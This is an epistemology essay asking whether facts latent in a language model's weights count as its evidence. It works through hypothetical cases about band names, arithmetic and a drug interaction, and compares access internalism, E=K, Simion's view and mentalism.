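Chicken sexers reliably sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it. Some philosophers think the sexers know which chicks are male even though it isn't rational for them to believe it. If that is right, the example shows only that knowledge doesn't require access, which an internalist about justification could accept. On E=K, however, knowing would be enough to give the chicken sexers evidence.

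Srinivasan thinks we sympathize with Nour because of the setting. Where false beliefs help sustain oppression, she argues, whether a person can see through them matters more than whether that person's own beliefs are reasonable from their point of view. Schwarz doubts that this is the full explanation. He imagines that the host isn't racist but has Asperger's, and that Nour has become sensitive to the signs because her brother has it. Her belief that the host has Asperger's still seems justified, although the case doesn't involve ideology.

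An internalist can reply that Nour has far more evidence than Norman. She can remember spending an evening with the man, and like anyone else she has a lifetime's evidence that impressions of people are often right. Srinivasan's description rules out her identifying the particular cues, but not her having this background evidence. If Nour had never had any reason to trust an impression of anyone, her belief would look much more like Norman's. Only internalists who allow such general evidence to justify a belief can give this reply. Those who insist that Nour have access to the specific cues have to call her belief unjustified.

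Johnson King (2020) argues in *Radical Internalism* that a reliable gut feeling is not enough for justification. Alice, a white woman, senses that her black colleague Liam treats her dismissively because she is a woman. Liam tells her that racial stereotypes make people see him as aggressive, and reminds her of times when he went out of his way to be polite. Alice dismisses this because she assumes that things are as they seem to her. Johnson King thinks that Alice's belief is unjustified even if she has detected sexism reliably. This verdict is plausible, but Alice ignores evidence against her belief, and Nour has no such evidence. The example therefore challenges the claim that reliability is always sufficient for justification, but does little to settle whether Nour's belief is justified.

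### Two readings of "on reflection"

On a strict reading, a fact is available on reflection only if it is in view now. When the model gives the wrong name, nothing in its context window states the truth about Oasis. A fact of the first grade comes into view only after the model thinks, and facts of the next two grades only after someone supplies a cue or a passage. Information that only a probe can find is present in the activations at that moment, but nothing suggests that the model can tell it is there. On this reading, latent facts of all four grades fall outside the model's evidence.

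On a generous reading, a fact is available on reflection if the model can retrieve it by thinking. This is closer to the usual definition, which does not require the thinker to be reflecting at the moment. Facts of the first grade qualify on this reading, if thinking counts as reflection. Facts that need a cue or the original passage do not, because the model can't supply either for itself. A researcher who uses a probe is like the observer who uses Norman as a thermometer. The probe's result may be excellent evidence for the researcher without being evidence for the model.

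The generous reading leaves some details open. A model may retrieve a fact the first time it thinks about a question and miss it the next, so an internalist has to say how often it must succeed. The model may also infer that the band was Oasis from other things it has stored. In that case, reflection has given it access to those other things, and the fact about Oasis is a conclusion from its evidence. Some internalists would also say that successful recall gives a thinker only the evidence that she seems to remember something. On that view, even a fact of the first grade would not itself be evidence.

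The two readings also fit different purposes. If evidence has to guide an answer, the model must be able to use it when answering. A model that has to reply at once can't use what it would find by thinking, but the same model could if it had time. Someone persuaded by the guidance argument might therefore say that two copies of a model with identical weights have different evidence if only one may think before it answers. This is less odd than it sounds, since a person with half a second to answer a question is also in a worse position than one with a minute. But this view makes evidence depend on test conditions, and many internalists would prefer to say that both copies have the evidence and only one has time to use it.

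### Whether the model is like Norman

In case B, the model adds 36 and 59 correctly, apparently by parallel paths, but reports the schoolbook method. Like Norman, it gets the right answer by a reliable process it can't describe.

The model differs from Norman in what else it can reach by reflection. Norman can't check where the President is by reflection, but the model can write out the addition and confirm its answer. It can also work out that the sum ends in 5 by adding 6 and 9. But it can't discover that one of its paths computed this digit and that its answer depended on that computation. An access internalist who accepts the generous reading can therefore say that the model has justification for answering 95, and even that its evidence includes the truth that the sum ends in 5. The internalist would deny only that its evidence includes facts about the path.

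Having this evidence is different from basing the answer on it, and access internalists need not claim that people have access to what their beliefs are based on. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon that makes its victims hold beliefs on bad grounds, such as wishful thinking, while making them think they reasoned properly. Egeland Harouny concludes that the victims can't tell what their beliefs rest on and so, like Smithies, restricts access internalism to propositional justification. Case B resembles a mild version of Schaffer's case. The model's false report is therefore no reason to deny that it has evidence for 95, although it may be a reason to doubt that it holds the answer justifiably.

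A better match for Norman would be a model that reliably sorted photographs of chicks by sex but had no other basis for its answers. An access internalist who accepts the verdict on Norman would have to say that this model has no evidence for its answers. If Egeland Harouny is right about Norbert Jr., the fact that training shaped the model to be accurate would not change that conclusion.

### Thinkers who cannot reflect

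A dog that hears a car in the drive seems to have evidence that its owner is home, though it can't reflect on what evidence it has. The same seems true of small children. If evidence requires access on reflection, it seems that neither dogs nor small children can have any.

Smithies replies that one can have justification to believe something without being able to form the belief. His principle implies that a child who has justification for a belief also has justification for a further belief about it, even if the child can't form that further belief. An idealised version of the child would hold it. Ideals of reasoning, like ideals of chess, may be beyond the abilities of those we apply them to. Smithies adds that children and animals can have justified beliefs without being responsible for them, because responsibility requires an ability to reflect. Egeland Harouny is less sure about thinkers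 who lack the concepts needed for such reflection, and is willing to restrict the thesis to those who have them.

This reply blocks the quick argument that networks have no evidence because they can't reflect. But it may also count too much as evidence. If everything in the weights belonged to the model's information, an ideally reflective version of the model would find the truth about Oasis whatever its grade, including the grade that only a probe can reach. Smithies can resist this result because he holds that what people have justification to believe depends on mental states they can detect by introspection. Idealising a thinker improves their reflection without adding to the states they reflect on. An internalist who follows him would have to show that a fact in the weights is already such a state before claiming that ideal reflection could use it.

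### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann argues that access internalists can't address the concern that makes Norman seem unjustified. The concern is that if a person isn't aware of what supports a belief, its truth is an accident from that person's perspective. Internalists respond by requiring actual or potential awareness of something that contributes to the belief's justification. Bergmann asks whether this awareness is strong or weak.

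Strong awareness involves conceiving of the contributor as relevant to the truth or justification of the belief. If this requires a justified belief that the contributor is relevant, then that belief requires another, and so on without end. Nobody can form infinitely many beliefs of growing complexity, so nobody would be justified in believing anything. Weak awareness involves being aware of the contributor without seeing that it is relevant. But Johnny is aware of his memory of the geography teacher, and from his perspective it would still be an accident if his belief about Reykjavik were true. Requiring weak awareness therefore doesn't achieve what internalists wanted.

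Smithies accepts a regress but argues that it is harmless because it is a regress of justifications, not beliefs. Egeland Harouny compares it to how anyone with justification to believe *p* also has justification to believe "*p* or *q*", "*p* or *r*" and so on, including sentences too long for anyone to entertain. This reply answers Bergmann if justification doesn't depend on what the thinker is able to believe. But those who defend access by appeal to guidance can't use it, because a justification can't guide anyone if no one could use it.

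Others reply that weak awareness can be enough. Jason Rogers and Jonathan Matheson point out that if a proposition seems true to someone, its truth is no surprise from that person's perspective, even if the person never thinks of the seeming as a reason. Norman's belief, by contrast, simply pops into his head. The difference is subtle, and Nour's strong conviction could fit either description. In a network, the closest equivalent to a proposition's seeming true may be a high probability for the corresponding answer. In case A the model gives the wrong band the higher probability, so this defence would not make the truth about Oasis part of the model's evidence.

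### Stored beliefs

The strict reading, which counts only what a person is currently aware of as evidence, creates a problem for human knowledge. At any moment we know thousands of things that we aren't thinking about, and Alvin Goldman argues that no present experience or conscious memory justifies our beliefs in them. On the strict reading, then, people have almost no evidence for most of what they know.

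Feldman and Conee offer internalists two ways to explain how these beliefs are justified. Internalists can say that the beliefs are justified in a dispositional sense, because the person has supporting reasons stored in memory, or they can count stored beliefs and memories as evidence in the full sense. Goldman had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind with the example of a train passenger who has just woken up and has not yet opened his eyes. The passenger is disposed to have visual experiences of the landscape, since he need only open his eyes, but he isn't yet justified in believing anything about its details. Feldman and Conee reply that the passenger has only the potential to acquire evidence, whereas a stored memory is a state the person is already in.

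Goldman also asks about evidence that is permanently lost. Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy and still believes it, but she has forgotten where she learned it. Feldman and Conee say she probably has other evidence she can retrieve, such as her knowledge that vegetables are generally healthy and that her memory is usually accurate. If she had no such evidence, they would doubt that her belief was justified. A language model is usually in Sally's position, since it rarely has a record of the documents it learned a fact from. An internalist who requires access to the adequacy of grounds would therefore ask what the model can find out about the reliability of its own recall.

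Human memory may also be less like a storehouse than these examples suggest. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, draws on psychological research indicating that memory alters information when taking it in and again when retrieving it, and that cues and recent thoughts affect the result. Frise argues that if a belief has to be a representation kept in storage, people have no stored beliefs for internalists to explain. If a belief is instead a set of dispositions, internalists can appeal to those dispositions as its justification, because they are mental. So it would be unfair to exclude a latent fact merely because the weights contain nothing like a sentence about Oasis, since people's heads may not contain one either.

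Case A differs from the stored-belief cases because the model's dispositions conflict. Goldman's Ichabod has forgotten all his reasons for a certain belief, but he affirms it without hesitation whenever he thinks about it. The model names a different band when asked, and gets the answer right only if it thinks first. This makes it less clear that the model believes the truth about Oasis. But Feldman and Conee's reply also covers stored memories that are evidence for other beliefs, and a memory can be evidence even when its owner fails to consult it.

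Applied to networks, their distinction counts facts of the first grade as stored evidence, because the model, unlike the passenger who opens his eyes, takes in nothing from outside while it thinks. For GPT-5 this would cover about a fifth of the facts in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues. Facts that need a cue are harder to classify. The cue brings new information, but the model, unlike the passenger, may already have stored something about the answer. We wouldn't usually say that a witness who remembers a name on hearing its first syllable had no memory of it before. If being in the stored state is what matters, many of these facts count too, and an internalist who wants to exclude them has to explain why evidence must be retrievable without help. Internalists who adopt the reply to protect ordinary human knowledge must therefore accept that a model can name the wrong band while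 having evidence for the right one.

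## The case for counting whatever the agent knows

Williamson's theory can also make the truth about Oasis part of the model's evidence, but for a different reason. On E=K, whether the fact is evidence depends only on whether the model knows it, not on whether the model can find it by reflection. Williamson reaches this view by considering what role evidence plays in an inquiry and what evidence must be like to play that role.

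### From the tasks of evidence to knowledge

We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. Evidence rules out hypotheses by being inconsistent with them, it is what the best hypothesis best explains, and it is what the probability of a hypothesis is conditional on.
2. Only propositions can do these three things.
3. Only true propositions can do them properly.
4. So an agent's evidence consists of the true propositions to which the agent has access.
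5. The relevant kind of access is knowledge.
6. So an agent's total evidence is exactly the set of truths the agent knows.

In *On Williamson's Account of Propositional Evidence*, Logins (2013) disputes the argument for the second step. Logins challenges the claim that we choose between hypotheses on the basis of our evidence and argues that treating evidence as what a hypothesis explains has counterintuitive consequences.

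To illustrate the third step, suppose a detective's evidence could include the false proposition that the butler was in Paris on the night of a murder in London. This would be inconsistent with the true hypothesis that the butler did it, so the evidence would rule out the truth. The detective would also be looking for an explanation of a trip that never happened. False evidence can also contradict other evidence, which cannot happen if all evidence is true, and probabilities conditional on a contradiction are undefined.

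Littlejohn, in *Evidence and Access*, also uses how people talk to support the view that evidence must be true. In one example, Green says that the prosecution's evidence includes the fact that Mustard's fingerprints were on the murder weapon. Peacock replies that the prints were not on the weapon, but that this is consistent with all the prosecution's evidence. The two seem to contradict each other, which is hard to explain if evidence can be false. True evidence can still mislead. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, true propositions about fingerprints and what witnesses said may make her guilt highly probable.

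Williamson defends the fifth step briefly, arguing that the propositions you know are available as evidence and that others are not, even if they may seem to be. Restricting evidence to what people perceive or introspect would leave out most of the evidence for the Holocaust, which consists of historical facts. Littlejohn argues that knowing a proposition is enough to make it evidence. If there were a conclusive epistemic reason not to rely on a proposition in deciding what to do, there would also be a conclusive reason not to believe it, so the person wouldn't know it. The claim that knowledge is necessary for evidence is easier to doubt, since an agent might have access to a truth in some weaker way.

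E=K counts everything people know as evidence, including the thousands of things they aren't thinking about. *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022) treats remembering as a form of knowing. Someone who turns away from an apple tree no longer sees the apples but remembers that they are there, and may go back when hungry. E=K likewise doesn't require a fact to be in a model's context window to count as the model's evidence.

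### The drug recommendation

On E=K, the probability of a hypothesis *h* on an agent's evidence is its probability given everything the agent knows:

P(*h* | *k*) = P(*h* and *k*) ÷ P(*k*)

Here *k* is the conjunction of all the truths the agent knows. The formula leaves open which starting probabilities to use.

Suppose a model must decide whether to recommend drug A to a patient taking drug B. The drugs interact dangerously, but the interaction is a latent fact for this model. Recommending drug A is worth +10 if it does no harm and −100 if it does, and withholding it is worth 0. If the probability of harm is *p*, recommending the drug has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. Recommending it is therefore better than withholding it only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

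Suppose that harm has a probability of 0.02 if the model's evidence excludes the interaction and 0.6 if it includes it. The expected values are:

- Interaction excluded: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8
- Interaction included: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56

Leaving out one fact lowers the probability of harm to 0.02 only if the interaction is unlikely on the rest of the evidence. Since the interaction would raise the chance of harm to 0.6, its probability on that evidence can be at most about 3% (0.02 ÷ 0.6). If that probability were 16%, withholding the drug would already be the better choice.

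Now suppose the model recommends the drug without thinking first. If its evidence includes the interaction, the model acted against its evidence. Otherwise, it made the choice its evidence supported, much like a jury that convicts a woman someone has framed. An access internalist would exclude the interaction on the strict reading, because it wasn't in view, but include it on the generous reading if the model could have retrieved it by thinking. A defender of E=K would include it if the model knew it, whether or not thinking would have retrieved it.

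Even if the expected value on the model's evidence was 7.8, the model may have been at fault. Williamson describes a man on a hiring committee who reads the CVs of candidates of his preferred race and gender much more carefully than the others. Everything he believes about the candidates may be knowledge, and his vote may fit his evidence, but he was not open enough to gaining evidence about the other candidates. A secretary who idly leafs through the same CVs with the same bias isn't negligent in the same way, because no decision depends on the secretary's reading. Similarly, a defender of E=K who thinks the model didn't yet know about the interaction could still criticize it for making a dangerous recommendation without thinking first.

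### What E=K implies about the two cases

E=K doesn't settle case A by itself, because the drug interaction is part of the model's evidence if and only if the model knows that the drugs interact. The same goes for the truth about Oasis. Encoding a fact may not be enough for knowing it. That depends partly on which definition of knowledge we apply to language models, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Defining Knowledge*.

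In Case B, if the model knows that 36 and 59 make 95, this truth is part of its evidence, even if it can't say how it reached the answer. An intermediate result is also evidence if and only if the model knows it. The model can know that the sum ends in 5 if it works this out openly. But the result of the path that computes the last digit may be only a step in the processing, not something the model believes. In that case, it isn't evidence and can't justify the answer the way evidence does.

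Williamson thinks that someone who sees blood on a knife can know it is there without basing this on a further proposition about how the knife looks. The proposition that there is blood on the knife is then part of her evidence, so its probability on her evidence is trivially 1, but this isn't what makes her belief knowledge. Someone who accepts this about perception could also count a network's answer to a sum as knowledge if the network computes it reliably, even without any stated grounds.

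### Disjunctivism

Disjunctivism began as a view about perception. When something looks red, either it is visibly red or it merely looks red, and disjunctivists hold that these are fundamentally different situations. John McDowell did most to extend the idea to epistemology. As Fratantonio and McGlynn explain in *Reassessing the Case Against Evidential Externalism*, the view implies that in the best cases of perceptual knowledge, a person has evidence that guarantees the truth of what she believes and that she can access by reflection. Her evidence that it is raining might be that she sees that it is raining. She couldn't have that evidence if it weren't raining, which makes the view externalist, but she can still tell by reflection that she has it.

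Williamson objects that the "either/or" adds nothing. Trivially, whatever looks red either is visibly red or looks red without being visibly red, and the second group is an unnatural mixture. He keeps what he takes to be the main insight, that we can't explain seeing as an appearance plus extra ingredients, or knowing as a belief plus extra ingredients.

Applying disjunctivism to facts in a network's weights requires extending it from perception to memory. A model would either remember that the drugs interact or merely seem to remember it. In case A, when the model answers without thinking, it doesn't even seem to remember the right answer. If it could retrieve the answer by thinking, and could tell that it was remembering rather than guessing, a disjunctivist who accepts the generous reading of access could count the fact as evidence. A fact that the model knew but could never retrieve would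 not qualify. The disjunctivist's claim is about the best cases, so it doesn't rule out less accessible evidence in other cases, but it gives no reason to accept such evidence.

This view treats Case B much as access internalism does. The fact that the sum ends in 5 can be part of the model's evidence, but facts about the path that produced the digit can't.

### Facts an agent is in a position to know

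Simion (2024), in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, defends an externalist view on which an agent's evidence can include facts the agent doesn't know. On this view, a fact *e* is evidence for a proposition *p* if and only if the agent is in a position to know *e*, and *e* makes *p* more probable on the agent's total evidence. A table right in front of you is evidence that there is a table there, even if you aren't paying attention to it, but a table that someone has secretly put in the next room isn't evidence for you.

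Simion counts an agent as in a position to know a fact if the agent has a capacity for producing knowledge that can easily take it up. Three things can prevent this:

- The fact may be of a kind that such an agent can't process. A car in the driveway is evidence to an adult that its owner is home, but not to Simion's three-year-old son.
- There may be too many facts to take in at once, in which case only the most readily available ones count.
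- The fact may be somewhere the agent wouldn't be expected to look. We are supposed to read the newspaper on the table but not a letter under the doormat.

What an agent can do depends on what agents of that type can do, so if prejudice stops someone from believing women's testimony, the testimony is still part of their evidence. But a mental state buried too deeply for its owner to access is not evidence.

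The drug interaction raises the probability of harm from 0.02 to 0.6, so the verdict on case A depends on whether the model is in a position to know about the interaction, which is different from whether it knows. Simion distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to come to know it. An agent is in a position to know a fact if its capacities need only take up the fact and process it. An agent that first has to turn around, open its eyes or phone someone is only in a position to come to know it.

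Thinking seems closer to processing than to phoning someone, so facts that a model can easily retrieve by thinking would probably be evidence. Facts it can retrieve only with an outside cue or the original passage probably would not be, and neither would facts that only a probe can find. However, an agent can also be in a position to know a fact through other facts. If the model could readily recall how the body breaks down each drug, it might be in a position to infer the interaction even if it couldn't recall it directly.

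In case B, the fact that the sum ends in 5 is evidence because it is easily available to the model and makes 95 a more probable answer. The fact that one of the network's paths computed a 5 is not available enough to the model to count as evidence.

Williamson considered a similar view in *Knowledge and Its Limits* and rejected it. He imagined someone who could come to know any one of many propositions but couldn't attend to all of them at once. A hypothesis might be highly probable given all of them together but improbable given any smaller selection. He objected that counting them all as evidence would make the hypothesis probable on a body of evidence "to which as a whole I have no access". Simion replies that limits on attention already restrict what an agent is in a position to know.

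Simion also offers a counterexample to E=K. Others tell a detective that John is a butler, that he is a very nice man with an impeccable record, and that the only butler fitting that description was seen stabbing the victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing the report of the stabbing, and he concludes that John is innocent. Simion argues that E=K makes this conclusion justified, because the detective doesn't know about the stabbing. A defender of E=K can reply that the detective presumably knows that someone told him about it, and that this is evidence against John. The reply is less useful for a model whose training text mentioned the interaction, because the model usually has no memory of the text to serve as evidence in place of the fact itself.

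### The armchair-access problem

Silins (2005), in *Deception and Evidence*, argues that externalism seems to let people learn too much from an armchair. Armchair knowledge is knowledge whose justification doesn't depend on particular sense experiences, even if the person needed some experience to acquire the concepts. Gary sees that a dial reads 0.4. On E=K, that is now part of his evidence, which leads to this argument:

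1. Gary knows from the armchair that one of the propositions in his evidence is that the dial reads 0.4.
2. He knows from the armchair that, if his evidence includes that proposition, the dial reads 0.4.
3. So he is in a position to know from the armchair that the dial reads 0.4.

The conclusion seems absurd, because nobody can read a dial by reflection. An externalist might reply that Gary already knew the reading from looking, so he has gained nothing. Silins answers with a second version. On E=K, Gary's evidence includes the proposition that there is a dial in the room only if he knows it, and he couldn't know it if there were convincing fake dials around. By reflecting on his evidence, he could therefore learn that there are no fakes, something he may never have considered. Silins still considers the problem a puzzle for externalists and not a strong objection. It closely resembles an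 older, unresolved puzzle about whether people who can think about water only because they have encountered it could learn by reflection that they have encountered it.

The argument needs more than the claim that people sometimes have armchair knowledge of their evidence. Fratantonio and McGlynn point out that this claim is plausible because we think of easy examples, which doesn't show that evidence about a dial is one of them. In *Armchair Access and Imagination*, Fratantonio suggests that externalists can restrict armchair access to evidence whose truth doesn't depend on the surroundings. Silins calls such a restriction ad hoc, but Fratantonio replies that it follows naturally from the definition of armchair knowledge, which excludes knowledge that rests on sensory evidence.

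Littlejohn considers the stronger principle that all of a person's evidence must be accessible by reflection alone, and argues that it leads to scepticism. The argument assumes that evidence is always true and that anything a person knows without inference is part of her evidence. If she knows without inference that she has hands, the principle implies that she could learn this by reflection alone. Since she can't, it follows that she doesn't know it without inference. Littlejohn thinks we should reject the principle rather than deny that perception is a direct source of knowledge. An internalist who keeps the principle can avoid this result only by denying one of the assumptions, and Littlejohn argues that denying that evidence is always true doesn't help.

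Externalists who give up the principle must explain why someone who can't tell what her evidence is may still be reasonable. Littlejohn compares her to someone who shoots at a jogger after blamelessly mistaking him for a mugger because his flashlight looked like a club. The shooter was reasonable and has an excuse, but wasn't justified. On this account, people are reasonable unless there was a reason against their action that they should have expected. A model with the interaction in its evidence might therefore be reasonable but wrong to recommend drug A. Its excuse is weaker if it knows that drugs often interact, because it should then have expected a possible reason against the recommendation.

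The puzzle about dials is less troubling for facts stored in weights. When a model retrieves the interaction by thinking, it receives no new input, but any justification it has still depends on the text it learned from. People also recall what they once read without looking it up, and nobody finds that absurd. In case A, the model doesn't recognize that it has the fact when it answers, so it lacks the first premise. But a defender of E=K who counts the fact as evidence has to accept that an agent can have evidence without being able to tell that it does.

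### Evidence without knowledge

Littlejohn agrees with much of E=K but doubts that evidence requires knowledge. If two drivers each see a real barn from the road, but the second driver's route is full of convincing fakes, many philosophers would say the second driver doesn't know she has seen a barn. The drivers are otherwise alike, and it seems odd to say that only the first has evidence that a barn is visible from the road. Littlejohn prefers the weaker view that evidence must be true and that anything known without inference is evidence.

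This revision could matter for networks, which often learn from text of mixed quality. Suppose a forum post that was right by luck led a model to believe that the two drugs interact. The model may not know about the interaction, but on a view like Littlejohn's the interaction could still be part of its evidence. The revision doesn't help with case A, however, because the main doubt there is whether the model believes the fact at all.

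Thomas Kelly presents a different problem. A deceptive visual experience leads someone to believe falsely that there is blood on a knife. She hasn't thought about how things appear to her, so she doesn't even believe that there appears to be blood on the knife. On E=K she may have no evidence for her belief, yet it seems more reasonable than a belief she adopted on a whim. Williamson concedes that she lacks evidence, and explains the difference by saying that she relied on a disposition that normally gives people knowledge.

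A model that trusts a misprinted leaflet in its context window could be in a similar position. The leaflet's false statement that drugs A and B are safe together can't be part of the model's evidence. If the model knows that the leaflet contains this statement, that fact can be evidence instead. If the model doesn't know this, a defender of E=K can still say that relying on such leaflets is generally a good way to gain knowledge.

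### Evidence the agent cannot use

E=K may also give agents stronger evidence than they seem to have. Silins imagines that Gary remembers having a banana with breakfast yesterday. He knows that his memory for such things isn't entirely reliable, so he is only 90% confident. If he does know that he had the banana, E=K gives that fact a probability of 1 on his evidence, so he is less confident than he should be. But his caution seems sensible. Language models raise the same problem whenever they know a fact but give the correct answer a probability below 1.

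High stakes make this harder to accept. If a model knows that two drugs do not interact, the probability of an interaction on its evidence is 0, so it would seem to have no reason to check, even if a mistake would kill the patient. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) holds that a person's evidence can change when their interests do. Weatherson also defends the claim that whatever is known is correctly taken as given in every relevant inquiry. Some things we ordinarily know can't be taken as given in every inquiry, so whether we know them must depend on our interests. On this view, a model might know that the drugs don't interact when it answers a quiz question but not when it advises a patient.

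The objection most relevant to case A is that E=K can credit a model with evidence that has no effect on its answer. Williamson answers a related objection by noting that nobody's evidence is fully transparent. Even if evidence consisted only of what people introspect, they would often find it hard to tell what their evidence was. This reply covers an agent who uses a fact without being sure it is evidence, but it doesn't explain why a fact the agent can't use should count as evidence.

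The difference can be large. Williamson uses an example, for another purpose, in which a number is chosen at random from 1 to 100. One piece of evidence is that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. That leaves 26 possibilities, 25 of them odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. A second piece of evidence, that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, gives the same probability on its own. Together they show that the number is 50. Suppose a model knows both facts but can retrieve only one of them in any attempt. Either one will make it confident that the number is odd, but on E=K its evidence includes both facts, which rule out an odd number.

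Williamson's objection to counting everything an agent is in a position to know seems to apply to stored knowledge too. People know far more than they can attend to at once, so they also lack access to their stored knowledge as a whole. A defender of E=K can answer that knowing a fact is enough to have access to it. But then the appeal to access no longer explains why stored knowledge should count as evidence.

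Another response is to deny that the model knows facts it can never use. In Williamson's more recent account of action, knowledge is the input to practical reasoning when all goes well, and action is the output. A fact that only a probe can find doesn't seem to play this role, but facts that the model can retrieve by thinking do enter its reasoning when it has time. Someone ordering lunch for a colleague may momentarily forget the colleague's nut allergy, which she has known about for years. On E=K, she had evidence against the dish she chose and failed to use it. The same could be true of a model that recommends drug A immediately but would have remembered the interaction if it had thought first.

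## Views that lie between the two

A person who forgets a colleague's nut allergy while ordering lunch still has the fact stored in her mind. A mentalist may count it as part of her evidence, even if she could not have recalled it in time. Other views tie evidence to what a person is thinking of, is aware of or can use. Their defenders mostly write about justification or reasons, and none of them discusses networks.

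### Everything in the mind

Feldman and Conee defend mentalism by comparing people whose beliefs differ in justification. Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned lobby, and both believe, from yesterday's newspaper forecast, that it is very warm today. When Bob goes outside and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. Similarly, an expert and a novice get the same view of a bird, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because she knows what woodpeckers look like. In each pair, a mental difference accounts for the difference in justification. Feldman and Conee conclude that nothing outside the mind is needed to explain such differences, though they admit that their examples don't prove it. An externalist can accept both examples and still say that differences outside the mind also matter.

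The woodpecker example is the most relevant to networks, because the expert's advantage comes from what she has stored. A network's weights might play a similar role, but they aren't obviously mental states and might only produce them, as good eyesight does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* explains that evidence must carry information or communicate it directly to the subject. The ability to identify complex shapes is therefore not evidence, even though it supplies evidence.

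The weights as a whole probably fit neither description. The same weights let a model recall facts, follow grammar and add, so asking whether they are a mental state is a bit like asking whether a brain is one. A mentalist should ask whether the weights put the model in a state that represents the truth about Oasis. The model's correct answer to the direct question suggests that they do. If the model can only infer the answer from other information it has stored, the relevant states represent that information.

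If the model is in such a mental state, a mentalist who counts everything stored will say that the truth about Oasis is part of its evidence in case A, even if only a probe can find it. The main difficulty is that this view seems to count too much as evidence. The encyclopedia describes someone who once heard reliable testimony that a newscaster, Mick Stuppagin, almost always gets the news wrong. The person still has this memory but can't recall it. When asked about Mick, they reason that most newscasters are reliable and conclude that he is too. If all stored states count, this conclusion is unjustified, even though the person could never discover the problem by reflection.

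A mentalist can avoid this result by counting only some stored states, and Feldman and Conee leave open which ones. But they treat lost information differently from stored information. Suppose Sally got her belief about broccoli from a disreputable tabloid and has since forgotten the source. In their view, forgetting has removed a reason for doubt, so her belief is now justified, though it still isn't knowledge. If every stored state counts, then whether a belief is justified can depend on whether a reason for doubt is gone or merely out of reach, and a person may be unable to tell which.

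### Only what one is thinking of

Feldman's own account of having evidence is much narrower. Perrine (2018) explains in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* that, on this account, a person's total possible evidence includes everything stored in the mind, but the person possesses only the part that is available and epistemically acceptable. Evidence is available only while the person is thinking of it.

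The case for some restriction is strong. Sara, who is in her thirties, has a deeply stored memory that it was raining on the third of March when she was three, which she could recover only with years of training and therapy. She doesn't seem to be already justified in believing that it rained that day. But this example doesn't support a restriction as severe as Feldman's, which leaves people with almost no evidence for most of what they know. Feldman could say that a sleeper knows things only in a dispositional sense. Perrine replies that if dispositional knowledge isn't really knowledge, the sleeper still doesn't know where she lives. If it is, some knowledge doesn't require justified belief, which evidentialists deny.

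A language model's context window is more like what is in front of a person's eyes than what the person is thinking of, because it can hold a very long document and the model may not use most of it. Similarly, someone absorbed in conversation can look straight at a patterned carpet without noticing that it has two shades of blue. Activations are a closer match for current thoughts, because they are temporary and vary with the input. Feldman suggested that people can think of some propositions without being conscious of them, so he couldn't exclude activations just because the model may not be conscious. But he would need to distinguish activations that amount to thinking of a proposition from those that merely contain information about it.

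If the context window determines what evidence a model has, the verdict on case A is the same as on the strict reading of access, so the truth about Oasis isn't evidence until the model writes it down. The verdict is less clear if the activations determine it. The probes that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues trained were given a proposed answer, so their success doesn't show that the right answer is active when the model sees only the question.

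On Kevin McCain's less restrictive view, which Perrine also discusses, a person has *p* as evidence relevant to *q* if they are aware of *p* or are disposed to bring it to mind when reflecting on whether *q* is true. This excludes Sara's memory but includes much of what a sleeper knows. Whether a person has a piece of evidence also depends on the question, so the truth about Oasis might be available to someone asked about the band but not when asked about the club.

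Perrine objects that the wrong things may come to mind. Ray is a scholar whose studies conclusively support one of his beliefs, but when he reflects on it he thinks only of his prejudices. He could summarize the studies if asked, so they still seem to be part of his evidence. McCain could instead require only an ability to bring evidence to mind by reflecting. Hal, however, can't follow a train of thought. He has many memories of visiting his sister in Nashville and always answers correctly when asked where she lives. Yet the revised view implies that, while he is thinking about something else, he has no evidence about where she lives. A model that can't generate thinking is in a similar position if thinking is its only form of reflection.

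### Belief without justification, awareness without belief

Adopting an unjustified belief doesn't put anyone in a better position to believe what follows from it. Many philosophers infer that having evidence requires justified belief, or even knowledge. Schroeder (2009), in *What Does It Take to 'Have' a Reason?*, makes room for a lower bar. To have a proposition as evidence, one needs only an attitude that presents it as true, such as a belief or a perceptual experience. Schroeder explains why unjustified beliefs are still no help:

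1. If someone's belief that *p* lacks justification, that person has insufficient reason to believe *p*, and so has conclusive reason not to believe it.
2. Someone with conclusive reason not to believe *p* also has conclusive reason not to rely on *p* when reasoning about anything else.
3. It is then irrational to rely on *p*, so the belief can't help to justify another.

On Schroeder's view, an unjustified belief provides evidence, but other considerations always defeat that evidence. If this seems too generous, Schroeder thinks it is because we easily mistake weak evidence for no evidence. Suppose you see someone who looks like Tom leave a library with a book under his shirt, but you know that Tom has an identical twin. Many epistemologists would say that you have no reason to believe that Tom stole the book. But you would have less reason if Tom were an identical triplet, so you must have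 some reason when he has only one twin.

The weaker requirement makes perception easier to explain. An experience can present something as true even when it is an illusion, though the experience can't itself be justified. Gary and the envatted Barry could therefore both have the proposition that there are bananas in the bowl as evidence.

In *Prospects for Evidentialism*, Beddor describes a problem for views that count any belief as evidence. Clarence believes for no good reason that he will be president one day. If this belief is part of his evidence, his evidence entails that he will be president, and so seems to support his belief completely. Schroeder can reply that defeated evidence gives no support, but Beddor points out that this reply requires a systematic account of how evidence itself can be defeated.

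Weakening the requirement in this way doesn't help with case A. The model gives another band's name instead of presenting the truth about Oasis as true. If that answer expresses a belief, the model has the falsehood as evidence, though the evidence may be defeated. The model may also give "Oasis" a small probability, but this is different from its seeming true that the band was Oasis.

Silva (2020), in *Possessing Reasons*, drops the requirement that someone believe a fact to possess it as a reason. Knowledge is a kind of non-accidental true belief, but belief is only one way of representing something as true. Silva uses "awareness" for any non-accidental true representation, and holds that someone possesses a fact as a reason only if they are in a position to be aware of it.

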